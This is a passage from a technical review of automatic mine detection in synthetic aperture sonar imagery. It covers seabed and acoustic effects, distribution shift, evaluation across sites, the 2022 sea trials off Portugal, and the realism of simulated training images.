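Soft mud can also return so little sound that shadows hardly stand out from it. Cook and Brown, in *Analysis of Shadow Contrast for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, measure this with a contrast ratio. If the seabed returns a signal of strength s and the noise has strength n in the same units, the ratio is

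(s + n)/n

Shadow contrast is the brightness of the open seabed divided by the brightness inside a shadow, where only noise remains. If the echo from sand is ten times as strong as the noise, the ratio is 11. If the echo from mud is only as strong as the noise, the ratio is 2, which Cook and Brown consider a reasonable starting point for a minimum requirement. At a ratio of 1, the shadow is invisible. Some seabeds approach that limit at long range, where the sound hits the seabed at a shallow angle and little of it comes back.

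A fully buried mine casts no shadow on the seabed, and little of the sound from MUSCLE's high-frequency sonar reaches it. *Detection of buried targets using a synthetic aperture sonar* (Kevin Williams, Thorsos and colleagues, 2002) reports that a 20-kilohertz sonar detected cylinders buried 15 and 50 centimetres deep, even at angles shallower than the critical angle, where a smooth bottom would reflect nearly all the sound. In separate measurements, buried spheres were clear at steep angles but generally not at shallow ones. Sand ripples may have contributed to the shallow-angle detections by scattering sound into the sediment, so the ripples that obscure a mine on the seabed might help reveal a buried one.

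### Shallow water and the speed of sound

In shallow water, some echoes reach the sonar after bouncing off the surface, an effect called multipath. They arrive late, so the software places them too far away.

Suppose the water is 20 metres deep and the sonar is 12 metres above the bottom. The direct path to a spot at a ground range of 60 metres is 61.2 metres long, and the path via the surface is 66.2 metres. If sound goes out directly and returns via the surface, the echo appears about 2.6 metres beyond the spot. The half-metre object's shadow is also 2.6 metres long, so these echoes from the seabed just in front of the object fall inside the shadow and turn it grey.

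A louder ping doesn't help, because it strengthens the unwanted echoes as well as the useful ones. Cook and Brown say that calculations for coastal waters must include multipath, but they assume a depth of 200 metres so they can leave it out. Hansen, Green and Callow add that where the seabed slopes towards the shore, multipath depends on the viewing direction. A mine there could have a dark shadow on one survey line and a grey one on another.

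Variation in the speed of sound blurs objects in the image. MUSCLE's beam is 5.7 degrees wide, so a spot 60 metres away stays inside it for about 6 metres of the vehicle's track. The round trip to that spot is about 15 centimetres longer from either end of this stretch than from the middle, and the software has to correct for the difference. A 2% error in the speed of sound makes the correction wrong by roughly 6 millimetres, because the software uses the speed to calculate both the distance to the spot and then the delays. The wavelength at 300 kilohertz is only 5 millimetres, so echoes that should reinforce one another partly cancel.

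Moving water can create features that look like part of the seabed. Hansen, Lyons and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Internal Wave-Related Features on Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, studied images that a Norwegian vehicle recorded during the centre's trials off Elba in October 2012. The first pass showed linear structures tens of metres long and several metres wide. These also appeared in the depth measurements, but were gone when the vehicle made a second pass the next day.

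The researchers suggest that the cause was boluses, pockets of colder water that can form after internal waves break. Internal waves travel inside the sea, between layers of different density. Sound slows down and bends in the cold water, which changes the brightness of the image and the apparent depth of the seabed. Saebo, Hansen and Lyons (2022) warn in *Synthetic Aperture Sonar Multi-aspect Differential Interferometry for Detection of Internal Waves* that people may mistake these structures for real features.

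### Currents and vehicle motion

A current from the side makes a vehicle crab, or point slightly away from its direction of travel. If the navigation system doesn't account for this yaw angle, the estimated receiver positions are wrong in a pattern that repeats with every ping. The image then contains grating lobes, which are false copies of bright objects displaced along the track.

Orescanin, Olson and colleagues, in *Classification of Imaging Artifacts in Synthetic Aperture Sonar With Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained a network to recognise such faults. They took 28 images from Norwegian and Italian waters, nearly all of good quality, and reprocessed them with a wrong sound speed, a wrong yaw angle or added noise. Their best network correctly identified the fault, or its absence, in about 93% of the patches they had held back from the training images.

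They then tested the network on a sandy seabed with trawl marks, from an area not in the training data. The network detected the deliberate faults fairly well, but it labelled the clean image as having a yaw error. Its uncertainty was high for those patches, which would have given an operator some warning. Software that checks image quality can therefore also suffer from distribution shift.

### New mine shapes

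Blanford and Williams write that training requires many unique observations of each target. A mine's appearance depends on the direction of view, so one picture of a new mine is not enough. A cylinder returns a long bright line when it lies broadside to the sonar and a short one when it lies end-on. A shape with sloping faces may reflect most of the sound away from the sonar and leave little highlight. A network trained without examples of that shape may give it a low score even on a seabed that is well covered in the training data.

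### What more varied training can cover

No classifier can tell whether a chip contains a mine if the chip would look the same without one. If a fifth of the mines in an area are buried too deep in mud for the sonar to reach, even a perfect classifier will find at most 80% of the area's mines, unless it also reports bare mud as a target.

| Cause | Main kind of shift | What varied training could cover | What it cannot recover |
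|---|---|---|---|
| Sand ripples | Covariate shift | Broken target shadows and ripples that imitate targets | Objects hidden in ripple shadows |
| Rocks and debris | Label shift if familiar, covariate shift if new | Unfamiliar kinds of clutter | Differences too fine for the sonar to resolve |
| Seagrass | Covariate shift | Short, ragged shadows | Mines hidden by a taller canopy |
| Mud and burial | Covariate shift | Half-sunk mines and faint shadows | Mines buried too deep for the sonar |
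| Multipath | Covariate shift | Grey shadows | Shadows as bright as the seabed around them |
| Sound-speed variation | Covariate shift | Mild blur and false seabed features | Detail that the blur has erased |
| Currents and vehicle motion | Covariate shift | False copies of bright objects | Detail that motion errors have erased |
| New mine shapes | Covariate shift, or concept shift if the navy redefines "target" | The new shape, given enough examples | Shapes that return no usable echo or shadow |

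These categories are approximate. When mud hides a mine completely, a chip that shows only bare mud may have a mine under it, even though similar chips were correctly labelled "not a mine" in training. This change is therefore partly a concept shift.

The recorded pings may still contain information missing from the image. The sonar moves while it collects the echoes for one image, so an object's shadow moves across the seabed, and ordinary processing blurs the shadow's edges. Hansen, Green and Callow reprocessed simulated pings to focus on the shadow of a one-metre plate among ripples, using MUSCLE's settings. Across 100 simulated images, this made the estimated outline about 2.5 times as accurate at the far end of the shadow. They tried only one ripple pattern and call the results preliminary.

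Tests at unfamiliar locations suggest that variety in training helps. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, trained networks on sonar chips from two locations and tested them on a third, using each of the three as the test location in turn. They scored each network by average precision, the area under a curve of precision (the share of reported targets that are real) against the share of targets found. All 14 networks scored higher when they had first been trained on photographs. One of the best rose from 52.2 to 75.9 out of 100, then to 85.1 when the training chips were also randomly zoomed and rotated. Another strong network gained only 0.4 points from similar changes to its training chips.

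The centre prefers small networks. A tiny network based on David Williams's design scored 55.4, and most of the large networks also scored in the 50s when Moore and colleagues trained them from scratch, so size brought little benefit without pretraining. All these scores may be somewhat high, because the researchers chose the training settings based on results from the same three locations.

Artificial variety can help even when it isn't physically realistic. In earlier work on recognising faulty images, Orescanin and colleagues found that flipping images along the track raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.2%. Flipping them across the track, which produces physically impossible images, lowered it to 81.0%. But zooming by up to 20%, which is also physically unrealistic, raised it to 92.0%.

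### Giving the network the imaging geometry

An object half a metre high at a range of 60 metres can cast the same 2.6-metre shadow as one about 0.26 metres high at 120 metres. The image chip doesn't include the range, so a network can't easily distinguish the two. The vehicle does record its altitude and the range, and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has tested whether these numbers improve classification.

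Warakagoda and Midtgaard (2022), in *Utilizing imaging geometry meta-data in classification of synthetic aperture sonar images*, first gave the network range and altitude as an extra input. They copied these values into a grid, passed it through a convolutional layer, and joined the result to the sonar image or to an early layer of the network. They report that this performed better than leaving out the geometry, but that a second method performed better than the first.

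The second method uses the geometry during training. A simulator draws an object of known shape at the same range and altitude as the object in the real chip, using the orientation and seabed slope estimated from the real image. The network then learns to produce similar internal features for real and simulated images of the same class, and dissimilar features for images of different classes. In a 2023 follow-up, Warakagoda and Midtgaard also used simulated images during testing, comparing each real chip with a simulated cylinder, truncated cone and wedge.

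| Use of geometry | Accuracy | Average recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.69% | 49.29% | 0.902 |
| Training only | 95.92% | 50.92% | 0.764 |
| Training and testing | 95.94% | 51.27% | 0.768 |

Average recall is the share of each class that the network labels correctly, averaged over the four classes. It rose by two points at most. Accuracy rose by 28 points, but about 92% of the test chips were clutter, so at least 20 of those points must have come from labelling more clutter correctly. AUC, the measure the two researchers prefer, fell sharply. They say the extra improvement from using geometry in testing does not seem significant.

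The reported average recall of 50.92% for the training-only method doesn't match the published counts for each class, which give about 61%. The researchers set aside about a tenth of their images for testing but do not mention keeping any site out of training, so the results don't show whether geometry helps at a new site.

The geometry-trained network recognised only 17 of 156 wedge chips and labelled the other 139 as clutter in all three ways of scoring it. A lack of examples may be part of the reason, because the full data set contained about 200 wedge images before flipping and shifting, compared with about 1,400 cylinder images. But the network also labelled 438 of 882 cylinder chips as clutter when geometry was used only in training, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

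## How did performance vary across recorded data from many sites?

The centre's scientists can use its database of MUSCLE images to test a detector or a classifier on years of surveys without going back to sea. These offline studies cover more targets and more kinds of seabed than any single trial. How well they indicate performance at a new site depends on which images the researchers set aside for testing.

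### Random images or whole trials

The simplest method is to shuffle all the chips and set some aside. With sonar data, this can put almost the same picture in both the training set and the test set, because each repeat pass by MUSCLE can add another chip of the same object. If an object appears in k chips and a share s of all chips goes into training, the probability that a test chip has at least one companion in the training set is

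1 − (1 − s)^(k − 1)

If each object has six chips and 80% of all chips are randomly assigned to training, there is a 99.97% chance that a test chip shows the same object as at least one training chip. A network could then score well by memorizing particular rocks and dummy mines.

A network can also score well on a random split by recognising which trial a chip came from. Gerg and Williams found that chips can carry traces of their trial. In an invented example, trial A supplies 500 target chips and 500 clutter chips, while trial B supplies 50 and 950. A network that can tell only which trial a chip came from, and scores every chip from A higher, reaches an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. Within a new trial it would do no better than chance, because it has learned nothing about mines.

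Holding out every chip from a trial prevents both effects, because the network is trained on no data from that survey. Holding out a location is stricter, since a laboratory may return to the same bay for another trial. *Deep convolutional neural network target classification for underwater synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (Galusha, Dale and colleagues, 2019) used location-based cross-validation, which excludes the test locations from training. Moore and colleagues used the same design to compare 14 networks at three locations.

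However, twenty thousand chips from five trials still represent only five surveys, so there are few places to test on. If those five surveys and the next one are equally typical of the places a navy might search, the next has a one-in-six chance of giving the worst result of the six, however many chips each contains.

### One detector, six sea experiments

Williams tested the centre's earlier MUSCLE detector on nearly 30,000 images from six sea experiments between 2008 and 2012. The images covered about 160 square kilometres of seabed at sites with diverse conditions and included more than 1,100 opportunities to detect a mine-like target.

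The detector Williams tested needed no training data, so it could not have memorised examples from the test set. But the test was not necessarily blind, because whoever designed the detector's rules may have drawn on some of the same surveys.

Williams broke the results down by target type, viewing angle, range, image quality, seabed and geographical site. Image quality and seabed conditions had the largest effect on detection, and apparently matter more than where a survey takes place.

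The detector has no training data, so distribution shift in the strict sense can't explain these differences. Some seabeds may hide targets, or the detector's rules may not suit them. The same causes may explain part of the drop in a neural network's performance on a difficult seabed.

The sample of 1,100 opportunities is large for this field, but an even split would leave about 183 per experiment. If every opportunity were independent, a measured detection rate of 90% in one experiment would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The true margin is wider because several passes over the same dummy mine are not independent, and it grows again when the results for one site are split by target type.

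### One classifier, five later trials

Gerg and Williams give the most detailed public results by trial. They trained on eight trials and tested on five later ones, which supplied 1,627 target chips and 23,099 clutter chips. The table gives the AUC of three of their networks in each test trial.

| Trial | Share of test chips | Magnitude only | Magnitude and power spectrum | Magnitude, pretrained on photographs |
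|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONM1 | 0.93% | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| GAM1 | 1.2% | 0.988 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| TJM1 | 9.8% | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| NSM1 | 28% | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| MAN2 | 60% | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.986 |

The magnitude-only network had an overall AUC of 0.984, but its performance varied between trials. It did well in four trials and noticeably worse in NSM1, where it ranked clutter above the target in 5.4% of target-clutter pairs, about eleven times the rate in TJM1.

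NSM1 may have been a harder site, but that can't fully explain the small network's ranking errors there. The network pretrained on photographs received the same magnitude chips and trained on the same eight trials, yet it ranked only 1.9% of the pairs wrongly. So the chips contained enough information to avoid nearly two-thirds of the small network's errors.

That still doesn't show that distribution shift was the cause. The small network's training data may have lacked examples of that kind of seabed, or the network may have been a weaker design for any difficult seabed. Gerg and Williams would have needed to retrain the small network on chips from NSM1 to distinguish between these explanations.

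The two smallest trials provide little evidence. One of them, ONM1, has about 230 chips and, if its share of targets was typical, only about 15 targets. The power spectrum appears to have made results worse in both trials, but a few unusual targets could explain that.

The network that received only the power spectrum had an AUC between 0.903 and 0.971 in each of the four largest trials, but only 0.885 when Gerg and Williams pooled all five. A pooled AUC also compares targets from one trial with clutter from another. The network must have got those comparisons wrong more often than comparisons within a trial, which means its scores were at different levels in different trials. No single threshold would then suit every trial. The magnitude-only results show no sign of this problem.

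The test sites may not all have been new. Gerg and Williams later remark that they did not split the data "over trial", which seems to contradict a design that holds out whole trials. The counts support that design, because the 13 trials divide into eight and five, and the five test trials account for all the test chips. But a split by date doesn't guarantee new locations. MAN2, which supplied 60% of the test chips, seems from its label to be the second trial in a series, so the training data may include an earlier trial from the same series.

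This test covers only the classifier, so it leaves out the targets that the detector missed, and the chip counts reflect the detector's performance only indirectly. Mondrian passed on about 10 clutter chips per target in the training trials and about 14 in the later ones. The ratio could have risen because there was more clutter on the seabed, because there were fewer dummy mines, or because the detector missed more of them.

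### The comparison with a human expert

*On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* claims that tiny networks matched or surpassed a human expert and that they generalised strongly. These two claims need separate evidence. The abstract describes the work as the first large-scale sonar classification study in which software compared favourably with a person.

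Matching an expert is useful for a vehicle that has to work alone, but how impressive the result is depends on the task. An operator normally sees the surrounding seabed as well as the contact. If the expert in the study saw only isolated chips, they lacked information that operators use at sea. One expert's score also doesn't show how much experts differ.

Comparing a network with a human expert could help distinguish a difficult site from unsuitable training data. If the network matches the expert at five sites but falls well behind at a sixth, the sixth must contain evidence that the expert can use and the network can't, so the network or its training is at fault. If both do badly there, the seabed is a more likely cause. An overall score wouldn't show which had happened, so the expert's results would be most informative if reported for each site.

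The claim of strong generalisation rests on images from "diverse environments and conditions". This diversity is good evidence of performance at new sites only if the test images come from places absent from the training data. For example, if a network were trained on a random half of the images from ten bays, the other half would only test it on bays already in its training data. The abstract does not specify how the images were split, so the claim is weaker evidence about new sites than its wording suggests.

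Gerg and Williams's results offer some support, because their small magnitude-only network belongs to the same line of work and had an AUC above 0.98 in four of five held-out trials. But every image came from MUSCLE's sonar, every chip passed through the same detector, and the targets were similar across trials. When Gerg and Williams plotted the network's internal features, the chips fell into groups of spheres, wedges and cylinders.

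This test used a familiar sonar and familiar kinds of dummy mine on a later survey, so it doesn't measure performance on an unfamiliar type of mine. It also can't establish how far performance falls as the seabed becomes less like the training data. Gerg and Williams describe the environments as varied but don't give the seabed type, water depth or amount of rippled sand for each trial. NSM1 might have had the only unusual seabed of the five, or the network might have coped with several unusual seabeds and failed on one.

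### A blind test on Australian images

A Canadian detector found 39% of the mine-like objects in an Australian test set. Its developers did not have the object positions for the test images, which made the test stricter in that respect. In May 2013, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) sent several participants the same side-scan sonar images. Fawcett and Connors (2014), in *Lessons learned from the DSTO Sonar ATR Challenge*, describe how their team at DRDC Atlantic used 654 images with known object positions for training and then processed 11,202 test images. The test images included sand ripples, heavy clutter, surface echoes and distortion from the vehicle's turns.

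The detector was mainly a Haar cascade, a method better known for finding faces in photographs, rather than a CNN. Like the cascade in the centre's earlier detector, it tests each small window of an image in stages, in this case by comparing the brightness of rectangular areas. Several overlapping windows usually pass around a promising contact, so the number that pass serves as its score.

Fawcett and Connors required at least six windows and an output of at least 1 from a matched filter, which compares the image with a template of a bright patch followed by a shadow. After DSTO released the answers, they tried other settings.

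| Setting | Mine-like objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 windows and a filter output of at least 1 (submitted) | 39% | About 7,000 |
| At least 6 windows, no filter rule | 85% | 40,448 |
| At least 20 windows, no filter rule | 70% | 11,555 |
| Window count adjusted for nearby clutter | 70% | About 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Extra classifier using highlight and shadow features | 70% | About 3,500 |

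The submitted version also kept at most five detections on each side of an image, which is partly why it had far fewer false alarms than the version in the second row. The filter rule, which caused the low detection rate, wasn't good at rejecting clutter either, perhaps because rocks and coral also produced a high filter output.

The clutter adjustment divides the window count at a contact by one plus the average count around it. A contact with 20 windows scores 20 on an otherwise empty seabed, but only 4 among rocks where the average count is 4. In effect, the detector raises its threshold where many things on the seabed resemble mines. At the same detection rate, the adjustment removed more than half of the false alarms.

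The 39% is not a clean example of distribution shift. With about a week for the whole task, Fawcett and Connors chose their thresholds by running the detector on a few of the test images and looking at the detections, rather than carrying them over from an earlier survey. The cascade had also trained on images from the same Australian collection.

The test shows that a detector can rank contacts fairly well and still miss most of the targets because one threshold is wrong. The team didn't notice the mistake when they looked at the new images, because they didn't know where the targets were. Fawcett and Connors conclude that a person or a program generally needs to recalibrate ATR in each new sonar environment. This also applies to a CNN, since it needs a threshold too, but the test provides no evidence about how well a CNN's learned filters would transfer.

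The 39% figure refers to 388 objects that Australian naval personnel had marked in the images. The detector also found 54 mine-like objects in images where the personnel had marked none, although the recorded positions placed a target there. People and software evidently miss different objects, and comparing only their overall scores would not show this.

### A thesis with access to MUSCLE images

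*Sonar Image Interpretation for Sub-Sea Operations* (Daniell, 2015) used MUSCLE images from the centre and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and side-scan images from the company SeeByte. Its main comparisons of detectors used two makes of side-scan sonar, Marine Sonic and EdgeTech, so they do not measure performance on MUSCLE data. Some of the side-scan targets were "augmented reality" objects added to the images, so the results depend partly on how realistic those objects were.

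Daniell addressed new seabeds by measuring the seabed texture around each detection and training a neural network to use it to reject false alarms. The method cut a Haar cascade's probability of false alarm by 70% while its probability of detection stayed at 85%. The sonars and targets differ too much for a direct comparison with the Canadian result, but in both cases using information about the surrounding seabed removed more than half of the false alarms without reducing detection.

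Daniell also built templates from the projections of three-dimensional boxes, so that their response did not depend on range or the target's orientation. For cylinders imaged with one model of sonar, these templates reduced the probability of a false alarm by 80% compared with the cascade, again with 85% of targets detected. This gain came from building the imaging geometry into the detector instead of having it learn every combination of range and orientation from examples.

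### Can outsiders check the results?

The MUSCLE database, which Dugelay and colleagues call "in-house", is not public, but some outside researchers have used parts of it. Daniell did so for the thesis, and the centre hosted Gerg during the work with Williams. *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification* (2020) also credits the centre with providing the data. Anyone who wants to repeat the centre's studies on the same images still needs its cooperation.

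Outsiders have had a public alternative since August 2026. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) describes more than 10,000 synthetic aperture sonar image snippets, recorded at 240 and 450 kilohertz during four years of surveys in several sea areas. The seabeds include mud, fine sand, gravel and rock. The labels give each target's shape and material, whether it is partly buried, how clear its shadow is and the type of seabed around it.

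The files are organised by frequency and then by scene, meaning the sea area and sediment type. An outside researcher could therefore train a network on all but one scene, test it on the remaining scene and repeat this for each scene. Williams published the 2,169-parameter network in enough detail for others to rebuild it, so they could use this method to compare small and large networks. However, they could not test the trained networks that MUSCLE carries.

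Zhang has not yet published a test across recorded data from many sites. Zhang defines tests that train and evaluate a network within one frequency band, transfer it from one band to the other, or mix the two bands, but leaves tests across seabed regions to later work. The conclusion refers to large drops in performance across frequencies, scenes and viewing angles, but Zhang reports scores only for tests within a single band.

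Even within one frequency band, results varied widely by target. At 240 kilohertz, a standard object detector had a mean average precision of 0.708, with values from 0.423 for spheres to 0.981 for one type of cone. At 450 kilohertz, cubes scored zero, but the data contained only two cubes. Comparisons between scenes would need a similar mix of targets in each, because low scores caused by many spheres could be wrongly attributed to a difficult seabed.

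The data set also can't replace a full survey. Zhang's team cropped the images around targets and adjusted their contrast with histogram equalisation, which may remove some of the differences in brightness between sites. Selected snippets can't show how many false alarms a network would raise over a square kilometre of empty seabed.

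## What did trials at sea reveal that simulation missed?

Recorded images can show the centre's scientists how their software performs where MUSCLE has already sailed, and simulation lets them try out survey plans, sonar designs and manoeuvres before taking them to sea. Simulation results depend on assumptions about the sonar, the target and the vehicle, and a trial can show that an assumption is wrong. In September 2022, the centre took its mine-hunting vehicles to two exercises off Portugal, where MUSCLE's existing detector found only 28% of the targets.

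### What the centre simulates

A survey plan starts from a curve showing how the probability of detection and classification varies with range, which Pailhas and colleagues write as P(y). Older planning tools such as MCM EXPERT treat the search area as a uniform channel and analyse a single cross-section of it. The centre's newer program works on a two-dimensional grid and predicts how well the survey will cover each part of the area.

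The program uses a form of simulated annealing to find good tracks. It changes the plan at random and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid settling too early on a mediocre one. It can minimise the average probability of missing a mine or make the coverage more even, and it can account for earlier surveys.

Several passes over one spot improve the chance of finding a mine there. If the passes view the spot from distances y₁ to yₙ, and each is an independent attempt, the probability that at least one of them finds the mine is

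1 − [1 − P(y₁)] × [1 − P(y₂)] × … × [1 − P(yₙ)]

Suppose a sonar looks to both sides and is assumed to find 90% of mines between 20 and 120 metres away and none outside that band. With tracks 100 metres apart, every spot away from the edges of the area gets two looks, so the survey should find 99% of the mines there. If the true chance per look is 28%, two looks would find only 48%, and reaching 99% would take about 14. Even 48% is optimistic if the mud that hid a mine on the first pass hides it again on the second. The predicted map would show none of this, because the program calculates it from the assumed curve.

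The centre also simulates echoes, mainly for the low-frequency sonar it has been developing to find buried mines. Dugelay and colleagues describe simulators that calculate how sound waves interact with an object. The centre used one of these, SPECFEM2D, to calculate the response of a PVC shell. It wanted a large database of simulated echoes for developing recognition software. Its scientists also found that the sonar could potentially distinguish objects made of different materials, but they had shown this only in simulation.

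Such a calculation needs the object's shape and the properties of its material and the sediment. A two-dimensional program also models only a cross-section, as if the object were infinitely long. Real objects can differ from the simulated ones in shape and condition. For example, a simulation of an intact oil drum would not have produced Hansen's image of the drum full of holes.

As an intermediate step, the centre ran an experiment in 2018 called TORHEX'18, which collected low-frequency sonar data on real objects from a rail at La Spezia. The rail kept the sonar on a known path, so the data contain real echoes without the navigation errors of a free-swimming vehicle.

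The centre has used the risk map from ESPMINEX18 to simulate a survey in which the vehicle changes course over sand ripples. The ripples are real, but MUSCLE recorded no images from the new course, so the expected improvement in detection is an assumption.

### The September 2022 trials

The trials took place during two exercises in the Atlantic between Sines and Sesimbra from 5 to 30 September 2022. The Portuguese Navy, the University of Porto's engineering faculty and a NATO initiative on uncrewed maritime systems organised the first, REP(MUS)22. NATO's Allied Maritime Command and Allied Command Transformation organised the other, Dynamic Messenger 22. The centre's mine programme joined the REP(MUS) series for the first time, working with Italian and German military test centres and the British Ministry of Defence.

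MUSCLE surveyed boxes of seabed along tracks from the new planning program and sent its position, its status and any possible targets to a command system at the surface. BIONDo's job was to inspect these possible targets. The centre also tested a draft standard for passing tasks between different nations' vehicles, and software that wrote mission reports for people to read.

Besides the detector and the classifier, MUSCLE carried software that mapped seabed types and calculated residual risk. It also ran newer networks that estimated a target's type and orientation and the quality of the image. These networks worked in real time, separately from the main detection and classification chain.

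According to Pailhas and colleagues, the newer networks detected and classified targets about as well as the older ones. Among the targets that reached the classifier, they also correctly identified the shape of 64% of the Mantas, which are low mines shaped like truncated cones, and 48% of the Rockans, which are wedge-shaped. Filtering contacts by the quality estimate removed about a fifth of the false alarms, but also a few targets. In one search area, the newer networks found two targets and raised one fewer false alarm than the older classifier.

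Pailhas and colleagues conclude that the trials demonstrated the full chain from survey to identification. They do not report how many contacts BIONDo identified or how many it failed to find again. The trials therefore showed that two different vehicles could carry out the steps in sequence at sea, but not how reliably.

### The detector missed most of the targets

MUSCLE's classifier receives only what the detector has marked, so no classifier could have raised the whole system's result above the detector's 28%. A classifier that accepted 90% of the targets it received would have brought the system to about 25%, and a perfect one would have added less than three percentage points to that.

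The same limit applies to the shape results. If 28% of the Mantas reached the classifier and it identified the shape of 64% of those, it identified the shape of about 18% of all the Mantas in the area.

Testing the classifier alone can't reveal this problem, because a system could match Gerg and Williams's high AUCs on image chips and still miss nearly three-quarters of the mines on the seabed.

After the survey, the centre ran the single-stage version, which applies the eight networks to the whole image, on the recorded data. It gave 56% of the targets a score above 0.5. The detector had missed at least half of these targets.

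Comparing the two methods is more informative than either percentage alone, because the seabed, sonar and targets were the same for both. The detector rejected at least 28% of all the targets even though the networks scored them above 0.5. The sonar images contained enough evidence to find those targets, so the detector's software caused the misses.

To hit 28% of the targets by chance, the networks would have had to raise about 4,200 alarms per square kilometre, assuming an alarm within five metres of a target counts as a hit. Pailhas and colleagues do not give the false alarm rate at the 0.5 threshold, but that many alarms would make a system useless, and they call the improvement significant.

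The missing false alarm rate matters more when judging whether the single-stage version is a better tool. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same number of false alarms per square kilometre and then count the targets each one found. Pailhas and colleagues show a map of the first 22 mine-like contacts from one search box, but they don't say how many were real.

### Why the figures don't prove distribution shift

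Pailhas and colleagues also don't report the number of targets. If both percentages refer to the same set of targets, there were at least 18. With 18, the detector would have found five and the networks ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the detector's 28% would run from about 10% to 53%. With 100 targets, it would run from about 19% to 38%.

A small number of targets would also weaken the comparison between the methods. Suppose there were 18 targets, and the networks found the five that the detector found plus five more. If the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same method about 6% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of targets, so the doubling from 28% to 56% could be strong evidence or only suggestive.

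It is also unclear whether the rates count each object once or each pass over it separately. If MUSCLE passed a mine four times and detected it once, the rate per pass would be 25%, but the mine would still be on the list of contacts. A commander could therefore judge the same survey poor or adequate depending on how detections were counted.

Pailhas and colleagues also do not describe the seabed or explain the low detection rate. Ripples could have broken up the targets' shadows, or some targets could have sunk into the sand. The sloping sides of Mantas and Rockans may have returned too weak a highlight. A fixed threshold could have been too strict, as it was in the Canadian team's test on Australian images.

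If the detector followed hand-written rules, as the centre's earlier detectors did, distribution shift in the strict sense can't explain its misses, because it had no training data. The networks did learn from training data, so distribution shift could explain why they gave 44% of the targets a score of 0.5 or less. They had learned from small chips but were now scoring whole images, and the Portuguese seabed may have been unfamiliar. To show that either change lowered the scores, the centre would need to retrain the networks on similar images, and it has not published such a test.

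### The processor could not keep up

The centre had planned to evaluate the single-stage version on board during the trials, but MUSCLE's processor could not run all eight networks in real time alongside the sonar processing. The vehicle therefore could not pass the additional detections to BIONDo during the survey.

The detector saves a lot of computing. If it marks ten places in an image, the networks have to process only about 5% of the pixels.

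Whether a vehicle can operate without a detector depends on how much time it has to process each image. If each image covers 50 metres of track and the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second, the processor has 33 seconds for each image. If forming the image takes 25 seconds and running each network takes two, only four networks can run in the remaining eight.

Four networks might have worked almost as well as eight. By the variance formula for an ensemble, averaging four networks gives only about 1.4% more error variance than averaging eight if the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.9, and 11% more if the correlation is 0.5. Pailhas and colleagues report no results for a smaller ensemble, so the trials don't show how much of the improvement would remain on the vehicle's own processor.

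### What a different simulation could have shown

The centre could have found the computing limit without a sea trial by replaying recorded pings to the same processor in a laboratory, at the rate they arrive at sea and with all the other software running. The limit would have appeared on the first day. A simulation can't reveal it if it runs the recognition software on a large computer or leaves out the sonar processing.

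Tests on land could also have partly revealed the detector's weakness. Running the detector and the networks over complete images from earlier surveys would have shown whether the detector was discarding targets that the networks could recognise. The centre knew that such failures happen, because Dugelay and colleagues had written in 2019 that recognition software can sometimes "fail completely to detect the target". But the centre needed images from Portugal to measure the 28% rate there.

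The centre could run each survey plan with several P(y) curves, including a pessimistic one. If predicted detection is 99% with one plausible curve and 48% with another, the planner knows that the result depends mostly on the curve, which nobody has measured at the site.

BIONDo's part of the mission could be simulated with realistic position errors. Pailhas and colleagues write that its navigation unit drifts by as little as 0.04% of the distance travelled on a straight course, and give the example of 4 metres over 1 kilometre. These figures differ by a factor of ten, since 0.04% of a kilometre is 0.4 metres. The difference matters because the acoustic camera has a 30-degree horizontal field of view. It covers about 4 metres to either side of the vehicle's heading at its maximum range of 15 metres, and only about 1.3 metres to either side at a range of 5 metres.

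With an error of 0.4 metres, BIONDo would usually arrive with the contact in view, but an error of 4 metres could leave the contact at the edge of the picture or outside it. Any error in MUSCLE's original position adds to this. BIONDo also can't control its pitch or sideways movement independently, so a simulated vehicle that moves freely in every direction would make the inspection look easier than it is.

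Even a more detailed simulation would include only what its developers thought to model. A trial at sea tests the combined effects of the seabed, the water, the targets and the vehicle's motion without anyone having to guess how they interact. The 2022 trials provided that test for one stretch of coast, but the result is hard to use to improve a simulator without a published description of the conditions.

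### How realistic do simulated images have to be?

Simulation could also supply training images of mines and seabeds that the centre has never recorded. This creates another distribution shift, because the network is trained on simulated images and then used on real ones. Blanford and Williams published an experiment in 2024 on the size of this shift. They worked at the University of New Hampshire and Pennsylvania State University, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, so this was not a study by the centre.

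Researchers built a synthetic aperture sonar that works in air, because they could control conditions far better in a laboratory than at sea. A small loudspeaker and four microphones moved along a five-metre track in 5-millimetre steps. At each step, the loudspeaker sent out a half-millisecond chirp that fell from 30 to 10 kilohertz. The images had pixels of about 0.9 centimetres.

The targets were seven solid polyurethane spheres, each 10.2 centimetres across, on a flat board. For the background, Blanford and Williams removed the spheres and covered the board with about 5 centimetres of small plastic pellets. Between scans they moved the spheres slightly or swept the pellets with a broom, always in the direction that would not leave ripples in the image. Each data set contained 32 scenes.

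They then simulated the same scenes with the Point-based Sonar Signal Model, a program that represents a surface as many points that each scatter sound. Each simulated sphere was perfectly rigid. The two researchers had calibrated the loudspeaker and microphones, so they could combine a real target with a simulated background, or the reverse, at the correct strength.

Fourteen small CNNs learned to tell real images from simulated ones. If a network can't do this, the simulation is good enough to fool it. Blanford and Williams converted each network's AUC, here written A, into a measure of apparent fidelity:

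α = −A log₂ A − (1 − A) log₂(1 − A)

An AUC of 0.5 means the network can't distinguish the two kinds of image and gives α = 1, while an AUC of 1 gives α = 0. The relationship is far from linear. At an AUC of 0.9, the network ranks nine out of ten pairs correctly, but α is 0.47.

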